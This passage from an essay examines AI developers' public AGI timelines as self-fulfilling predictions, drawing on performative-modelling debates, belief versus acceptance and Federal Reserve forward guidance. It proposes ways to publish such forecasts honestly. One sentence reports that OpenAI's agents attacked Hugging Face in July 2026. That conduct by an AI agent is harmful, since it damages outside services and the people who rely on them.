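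| Effect of the announcement | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C vote for X if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C vote for X if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the third row, the ratio is below 1, so X's victory is evidence *against* the analyst's view of A, even though the prediction came true. If an announcement guarantees the result whatever A does, the ratio is 1 and the victory isn't evidence for or against that view.

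AI companies could be in any of these positions. If a laboratory that is behind schedule moves all its staff onto the announced project, while one on schedule carries on as usual, success could even be a sign that the research was in trouble. If investors inspect a company's unreleased results before investing, publicity will mostly help companies that are already doing well, and success will be stronger evidence that the research was going well than if the prediction had been kept secret.

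The opposite mistake is to assume that any prediction that comes true did so because it was published. In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) imagines a model predicting that paying people to get vaccinated will achieve a certain uptake, which leads a government to pay them. The uptake matches the prediction, but people would have been vaccinated anyway to protect their families. OpenAI's research intern may similarly have been ready on time for reasons unrelated to the public deadline.

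Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, replies to Kopec that this is a technical problem, because a prediction's effect on its own outcome is an ordinary statistical bias that econometric methods can in principle remove. The invented example supports this, since an investor who knows that publication raises the chances of success to 70% and 35% can calculate the correct answer, 46%, and no philosophical puzzle remains.

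Those figures are hard to find. If publication raises the struggling developer's chance to only 20%, the answer is 60%, and if it raises it to 50%, the answer is about 38%. Researchers could compare many option prices from before and after the Black–Scholes formula was published, but OpenAI's 2028 deadline will pass only once. Cejka is probably right in principle, but investors will have to guess the size of the correction for predictions like this one.

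### Whether forecasters may try to change the outcome

Philosophers of science argued about a related question during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many epidemiological models predicted exponential growth in infections, but growth was often only linear, apparently in large part because people changed their behaviour when they heard the predictions. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) describes the dispute that followed. In 2021 Philippe van Basshuysen, Donal Khosrowi and two colleagues argued that such models could deserve credit for the precautions they encouraged, even if their predictions were poor. They compared the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle.

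Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard objected in 2022 that influencing people "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits of measures such as social distancing outweigh the drawbacks, and they need honest estimates to decide. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to keep people at home makes that decision for them.

In their 2021 paper, van Basshuysen and Khosrowi accepted that people could praise a model's influence afterwards, but said scientists should not build or choose a model for the influence they expected it to have. Khosrowi later proposed that modellers should make the same choices regardless of which social outcome they personally favour.

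In his 2023 reply to Winsberg and Harvard, van Basshuysen argued that influencing events can be a legitimate purpose of modelling in its own right. Economists, for example, design auctions and systems for matching organ donors with patients to change what happens. He thinks influence is wrong when it relies on deception. A modeller may publish an accurate estimate of a disease's risks in the hope that more people get vaccinated, but may not exaggerate the risks for that purpose, even if exaggerating would do more good.

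Ortmann doubts that scientists can always stay out of it. If an economist expects a forecast to cause a bank run, ignoring that expectation doesn't make the forecast innocent. He identifies four possible wrongs in using a forecast to steer people:

- disguising persuasion as prediction
- taking over a role that belongs to someone else, such as an elected politician
- misrepresenting the subject of the forecast
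- pushing people towards an outcome they may not want

An economist who openly designs an auction for a government commits none of these wrongs. Ortmann argues that even covert steering can be justified under narrow conditions, when existing forecasts already do harm. His example is climate change, which is often described as a situation in which each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe this, they may give up on cutting emissions, so scientists affect the outcome whether they repeat the description or replace it.

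#### How far this applies to companies

Companies have more freedom than scientists to make self-fulfilling predictions. Ortmann suggests that people may accept such predictions from politicians, central bankers and entrepreneurs because their job is obviously to change things. For example, a founder who tells investors that her start-up will succeed deceives nobody about what she is doing.

That excuse is weaker when a developer advises a government. Officials who read Anthropic's predicted date in a policy submission needed an estimate, and they had less reason than investors to expect a sales pitch. The comparison with central banks is also limited, because legislators give a central bank its mandate and can change it, while AI companies have no similar mandate from the people who would bear the risks of faster AI.

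The rule against deception applies to companies unchanged. By van Basshuysen's standard, a developer may publish its honest estimate in the hope of attracting funding, but it may not move its predicted date two years earlier to attract more. Carelessness can mislead people just as badly. Anthropic's website summary gave readers a firmer forecast than its submission did, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

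A useful test, suggested by Khosrowi's proposal, is whether OpenAI would have announced March 2028 if that date had made it harder to raise money. Outsiders can't check this, but a company could ask staff with no role in fundraising to write its forecasts, and then publish them unedited.

Van Basshuysen worries about performative power that is concentrated in a few hands and out of proportion to the evidence. Frontier developers are few, but they have *epistemic credentials*, or grounds for being believed. They can test models that nobody else has seen, so their claims about what those models can do today deserve considerable weight. Their credentials for predicting dates several years away are much weaker. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Today's developers may do better,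 since the analysis predates modern language models, but they haven't yet shown it. Van Basshuysen would sometimes welcome more predictions that influence outcomes, if they came from a wider range of people.

### Ways to improve the forecasts

The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend could cover policy as well as investment. In an invented example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 12% chance if companies invest $500 billion a year, a 20% chance if they invest $1 trillion, and a 15% chance if they invest $1 trillion but a new law requires outside tests before each large training run. An official could see from these figures how much the law would lower the chance of AGI by 2030, but could not see this from a single estimate of 17%.

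Conditional forecasts can mislead too. Companies will probably invest more if research is going well, so AGI may be more likely in futures with high investment even if the extra money makes no difference. Forecasters would need to say whether they are estimating what would happen if someone *caused* investment to rise.

Publishing a conditional forecast can also change whether it is true. Ortmann gives the example of an economist who correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. If the economist keeps repeating this, customers may become so nervous that 5% is enough. He thinks the comparison with a doctor works poorly in such cases, because a patient can decide alone whether to live more healthily, whereas each bank customer has to guess what the others will do. AI investment is more like the bank case, since a forecast of what $1 trillion would achieve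 may encourage each investor to expect the others to invest.

Forecasters could instead build the public's expected reaction into their models and look for a forecast that would remain accurate after people responded to it. Ortmann points out that even if forecasters had the data to do this, the choice to include the reaction would still be partly political, because including it can favour a different outcome than leaving it out.

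Independent forecasters would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outside researchers should try to find errors in influential models. They give two examples of problems with the tests that forecasts rely on. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public chatbot ranking, and this version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

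Outsiders need information that AI companies control. The best evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research is in the companies' internal records, which each company has a reason to keep from its competitors. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sharing these records might require industry agreements or government action. Independent forecasts can also do harm, since investors may trust them more and therefore react to them more strongly.

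Published track records would make it easier to judge whom to trust. For each prediction, a developer would need to state a probability, a deadline and an exact test, and name someone else to decide whether the prediction came true. If Amodei had specified whose code he meant and how to count it, people would have had much less to argue about seven months later. However, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. If publicity helped a developer meet its dates, the developer's record would also exaggerate how well it predicts what would have happened without the publicity.

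A developer could help estimate how much publishing a forecast affects whether it comes true by keeping some of its forecasts secret. Suppose it gives 40 one-year predictions to an auditor, who publishes a random half and keeps the rest sealed until their deadlines. Random selection would prevent the developer from publishing only the predictions it was most confident about. If 14 of the 20 published predictions came true and 9 of the sealed ones did, the difference would be a first estimate of publication's effect. With so few predictions, the difference could be due to chance, so the auditor would need to repeat the exercise over several years or combine results from several companies.

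## Whether the announcements can be treated as mere planning devices

A company can plan for AGI by 2030 without expecting it to arrive by then. If a published date is only a planning device, nobody should count it as a failed forecast when the year passes without AGI. Philosophers have described how people plan on things they don't believe, and their account supports part of this defence.

### Accepting without believing

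A couple planning an outdoor wedding think the chance of rain is only 20%. They still plan as if it will rain and hire a marquee, because a soaked wedding would be far worse than the cost of the marquee.

Philosophers would say that the couple *accept* that it will rain, although they don't believe it. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter quotes L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something and using it as a premise. People can choose what to accept, whereas their beliefs mostly follow the evidence. They can accept a claim however confident they are in it, and they can accept it in one setting only. Soter's example is a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent when she is in court, but not when she is at brunch with her friends.

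Michael Bratman thinks practical pressures can make this reasonable. His *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition or pretence. The couple aren't pretending, since they pay for a real marquee. Cohen adds that acceptance is all or nothing, while belief comes in degrees. A guest who sees the marquee can't tell whether the couple thought rain was 20% or 60% likely.

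### The planner's defence

Applied to AI developers, the defence has three steps:

1. A developer can plan for early AGI without believing that it will come early.
2. A developer that publishes a planning assumption claims only to be planning on it.
3. Therefore, the developer has said nothing about how likely early AGI is, and nobody can fault it as a forecaster.

The first step is right, but the second is not quite right, because a plan makes sense only if its assumption is likely enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can spend $1 billion on safety measures that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI came early. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of early AGI is above 5%. By publishing the plan, the developer implies that it puts the chance above 5%.

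That claim is weak, but it is still about likelihood. Google DeepMind's safety paper goes further and argues that AGI by 2030 is "plausible". Critics can fault the paper if AGI by 2030 was never plausible, but not simply because 2030 passes without AGI.

#### What happens when an assumption is published

People can still understand that an assumption was made for a particular purpose after it becomes public. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asks whether jurors should declare in their verdict what they believe or what they accept. Jurors may acquit someone they think is probably guilty because the prosecution hasn't proved its case. Most newspaper readers understand that "not guilty" doesn't mean "innocent", because they know what the prosecution has to prove.

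Readers have no such convention for AI dates. In *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 presented OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher as a bet by Sam Altman. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a date OpenAI "hopes" to meet. Daily Sabah reported it as a prediction, then called it a goal a few lines later. The reporters aren't entirely to blame, since OpenAI itself had mixed predictions with goals.

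Outsiders also can't tell how likely a developer thinks its own assumption is. The DeepMind paper uses the word "plausible", which would fit a co-author who thought the chance was 10% as well as it fits Shane Legg, who later gave a 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

The developer's assumption that AGI will come early was sensible for its safety measures, but other people face different decisions. Imagine a power company that can spend $10 billion on a plant that will bring in $16 billion if AGI comes early and nothing if it doesn't. The plant breaks even on average only if the chance of early AGI is at least 62.5%. If the company adopts the developer's assumption and builds the plant when the true chance is 15%, it loses $7.6 billion on average.

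#### When others have to plan around it

A developer's rivals may have to react to its planning assumptions even if they think those assumptions are false. If a developer buys most of next year's chips because it is planning for early AGI, its rivals and other chip buyers face a shortage, even if everyone, including the developer, thinks early AGI is unlikely.

Plans also narrow later choices, because they filter out options that don't fit them (Bratman 1999). A single laboratory that might run out of time can reasonably set aside slower foundational research, as the DeepMind team does. But if universities and funders also assume that time may be short, and AGI then takes until 2040, the field will have neglected research it had time to do.

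The defence therefore protects a developer that clearly labels a date as an assumption from only one criticism, that it made a false prediction. The developer can still be responsible for what the announcement caused. If a cinema manager tells the audience "we are treating this as a fire" and forgets to mention that it is a drill, he has said nothing false, but people would rightly blame him for a crush at the exits.

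### Preparing for a date and working towards it

Hiring a marquee in case of rain doesn't affect the weather, but a frontier developer's plans can affect when AGI arrives. "Planning for early AGI" can therefore mean preparing for it or helping to bring it about. A developer prepares by protecting its models from theft or writing safety tests that it can run at short notice. Ordering chips for larger training runs or automating its researchers' work helps to bring AGI about.

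In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains when it is right to treat the future as fixed. Her example is someone with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the person does. The sensible response is to plan around that risk. She calls this the "fatalistic attitude" and thinks it suits only outcomes that a person's efforts cannot affect.

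A school preparing its pupils for AGI by 2030 can treat the prediction much like a weather forecast, because it has almost no influence over whether AGI arrives. A frontier developer can do this only in part, because its own work affects the outcome. Suppose Google DeepMind thought the chance of AGI by 2030 was 30%, and that it would be 25% if DeepMind stopped building more capable models. Most of the risk would be outside its control, but the remaining five percentage points would depend on whether it kept building them.

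The same sentence can announce a plan to prepare for a system and a plan to build it. "We plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" sets a deadline for a safety team's tests and for the engineers building the system. OpenAI wants the system to help with alignment as well as with making AI more capable. An official who takes the statement only as preparation may miss that OpenAI is also trying to build what it is preparing for.

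The two cases differ in how the planner would feel if the expected event didn't happen on time. The couple would be delighted by a dry day. OpenAI would presumably be disappointed to reach April 2028 without an automated researcher, although some of its safety staff might be relieved.

People can also use an assumption as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do more damage. White objects only to the first Pierre, because that Pierre uses his expected failure to gain something that a better friend would have to give up.

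A developer might similarly assume that the industry will build AGI soon whatever anyone says. It limits the damage if it responds by testing its models for dangerous abilities earlier. But if it decides that caution is pointless and cuts its testing to win customers, it profits from a failure that it is helping to cause. The comparison is imperfect because Pierre predicts his own weakness, while developers mostly point to their rivals' weakness.

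### Why a company's date is partly an intention

A tennis player can say "I'm going to lose" because she has seen her opponent play or because she has decided to throw the match. Hieronymi uses this kind of case to distinguish prediction, which rests on evidence about what will happen, from decision, which rests on reasons for acting.

Some philosophers, influenced by Kant, hold that people can't both predict and decide their own actions from a single point of view. They argue that if someone is certain what she will do, she has nothing left to decide, and that if she seems certain beforehand, she must already have decided. Hieronymi disagrees. If a trusted friend tells you that you will adopt a child, you may believe it without yet seeing the reasons as your friend expects you to, and the decision remains yours. She concludes that a confident prediction and a decision can coexist, as long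 as the outcome still depends on the decision.

A company's date for its own product is usually both a prediction and a statement of intent. OpenAI can predict when it will have an automated researcher partly from its test results and partly from its decision to build one. But the decision doesn't guarantee the result. Someone who decides to go for a walk can normally go, whereas OpenAI might spend everything it has and find that the research doesn't work.

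In an invented example, OpenAI has a 90% chance of sticking with the project until March 2028, and a 40% chance of success if it does. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. An outsider who asks why the date is realistic may hear how determined the company is, which is evidence for the 90% but much weaker evidence for the 40%. Announcing the date could raise both figures by making it embarrassing to give up and by attracting money. If they rose to 95% and 45%, the overall chance would be about 43%.

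Whether a date is purely a prediction or partly an intention matters most to governments. An official who takes it as a prediction about technology will prepare for it. If it is partly an intention, the government can also ask the company to change its plans, or require it to by law.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Central banks have had the same difficulty with dates. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero and couldn't cut much further. In August 2011 it announced that economic conditions were likely to keep rates exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. It later extended the date to late 2014, and then to mid-2015.

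People could read these dates as the Fed's forecast of a weak economy that would need low rates, which is bad news, or as its commitment to keep rates low even after the economy recovered, which would encourage people to spend now. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) called the forecast *Delphic* guidance, after the oracle, and the commitment *Odyssean*, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

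Even members of the Fed's policy committee disagreed about the purpose of its guidance or found it unclear. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and regularly attended the committee's meetings, asked in a speech published by the Chicago Fed (2012) whether "late 2014" was a promise or simply a policy expectation.

Audiences had often inferred forecasts from the Fed's statements before. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher rates between 1994 and 2007, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts. Higher rates should increase unemployment, so the forecasters had apparently concluded that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than they had thought. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, a later study by Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), attributed such puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance.

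*Forward guidance and heterogeneous beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2018) examines how professional forecasters revised their two-year forecasts after each of the three dated announcements. Forecasters counted as optimists if their revisions for both inflation and consumption were above average, a pattern that fits an Odyssean reading of the announcements. They counted as pessimists if both revisions were below average, which fits a Delphic reading.

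| Announcement | Date given for low rates | Fits Odyssean | Fits Delphic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | mid-2013 | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| January 2012 | late 2014 | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| September 2012 | mid-2015 | 36% | 24% | 40% |

The percentages alone prove little, because chance would put about a quarter of the forecasters in each group if the two revisions were unrelated. Interest-rate forecasts are better evidence. After the August 2011 announcement, optimists cut theirs by 0.41 percentage points and pessimists by 0.38, so the two groups agreed about what the Fed would do. But based on the Fed's past behaviour, the optimists' view of the economy implied a rise of 0.35 points, while the pessimists' view implied a fall of 0.37. The optimists seem to have expected the Fed to set rates lower than it usually would, while the pessimists expected it to behave as usual in a worse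 economy.

Nobody asked the forecasters how they interpreted the announcements, so Andrade and colleagues had to infer it. But the forecasters were professionals who followed the Fed closely, and they disagreed less about interest rates one and two years ahead than at any time since at least 1982. They could agree on the date and still disagree about what it meant. In Andrade and colleagues' model, a longer commitment becomes counterproductive once enough people interpret it as bad news.

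### Classifying the developers' statements

The same labels show how much OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's statements differ:

| Statement | Type |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is "pretty confident" of significant AI discoveries in 2028 and beyond | Delphic |
| OpenAI's "internal belief" that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028 | Delphic |
| OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 | Weakly Odyssean |
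| OpenAI's contracts for computing power | Odyssean, as far as the contracts bind it |
| Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years | Delphic |
| Google DeepMind's safety plan treats AGI by 2030 as plausible | Working assumption, weakly Delphic |

OpenAI's goal is only weakly Odyssean because Altman said the company might totally fail to meet it. OpenAI also has less control over the outcome than a central bank has over its interest rate. It can commit money and staff, but it can't commit to making a discovery. The DeepMind assumption commits the team to an approach to safety research and doesn't commit anyone to building AGI by 2030.

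People reacted to the Fed's dates in opposite ways depending on whether they read them as forecasts or commitments, but OpenAI's date may lead a rival to speed up on either reading. A rival that reads it as a forecast will suspect that OpenAI has impressive unreleased results, and one that reads it as a commitment will expect OpenAI to spend heavily. Investors have more reason to care which it is, because they could lose a lot of money if OpenAI commits to spending without good results to justify it.

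Odyssean guidance, in which a central bank promises future action, has a weakness that matters for AI safety. The bank benefits from the promise once people believe it, but may later prefer not to keep it. Campbell and colleagues point out that policymakers have only their reputations to hold them to such promises. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training, which it dropped in 2026, was a promise of this kind.

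### The case for publishing

Developers could avoid misleading people by keeping their assumptions private, but then outsiders could not find and fill the gaps in their plans. Because the DeepMind team listed its assumptions, a critic can see that much of its plan would fail if AI were built in a new way, and a university could decide to fund the foundational research that the team left aside.

Planning for unlikely events is also good practice. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way, as scenarios plausible and serious enough to need a plan. They also warn that governments would have to compress their preparations drastically if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some laboratory leaders expect. In that case, an early warning would be useful even from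 a company with a commercial interest in giving it.

Publishing also lets outsiders check developers' progress. In a follow-up to its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI argued that governments should require laboratories to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. Anyone who doubts the March 2028 goal can compare later figures with these.

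The evidence that public dates lead to more safety work is weaker. OpenAI reported that the documented workweeks it devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026. But growth picked up significantly after the company responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, nine months after it had announced the 2028 goal, so the attack probably contributed more to the increase than the date did.

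### How to publish a working assumption

A developer could keep most of these benefits and mislead fewer people by publishing more than a date. An invented example might read:

> For safety planning only, we assume AGI could arrive by 2030. We put the chance at 15%. We will drop this assumption if the length of tasks our systems can complete stops growing for a year. We expect some investors to treat this as a forecast and spend more, which could bring AGI forward by a few months.

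A company can open an announcement by saying that the date is an assumption and explaining what it is for. This takes almost no effort, but journalists may leave the label out, and it has to be consistent with the company's other statements. OpenAI included such a label in its follow-up report, where it warned that "our reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Readers still have to work out how pursuing full RSI differs from the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher.

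**The probability** is the most useful addition, because acceptance hides how likely the developer thinks the prediction is. The imaginary power company would see that 15% is far below the 62.5% it needs. Even a low probability can attract money, though. If a developer's experts disagree widely, it would be more honest to publish the range of their estimates than an average.

*A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass 2009) examines a related problem in contract law. Nobody intends to keep a promise whatever happens, but a promise can still be fraudulent if the person making it hides certain conditions on that intention. A builder misleads a customer if he promises to start on a roof in May but secretly intends to do so only if no better-paid job turns up. A developer's goal isn't a contract, but investors and officials would similarly want to know whether the company would give up its 2028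 date if safety tests went badly.

The Fed moved in this direction in December 2012, when it replaced its dates with thresholds for unemployment and inflation. Sarma and colleagues suggest comparable triggers for AI. For example, planners who expect AGI to take decades should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A developer that plans for early AGI also needs triggers for moving its assumed date later, because otherwise it will only ever move that date earlier.

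Developers will find the expected reactions the hardest part to write, because they don't know how much money a predicted date will attract. An estimate could even backfire by encouraging investors to follow one another. It would still be useful to officials, who could see that the company had considered its influence and ask how it was limiting that influence.

None of this helps if the words "for safety planning only" are untrue. The DeepMind team could write them honestly about its own work, but DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is also spending heavily on AI infrastructure. If proposals for new data centres use the same 2030 date, it is no longer an assumption for safety planning only.
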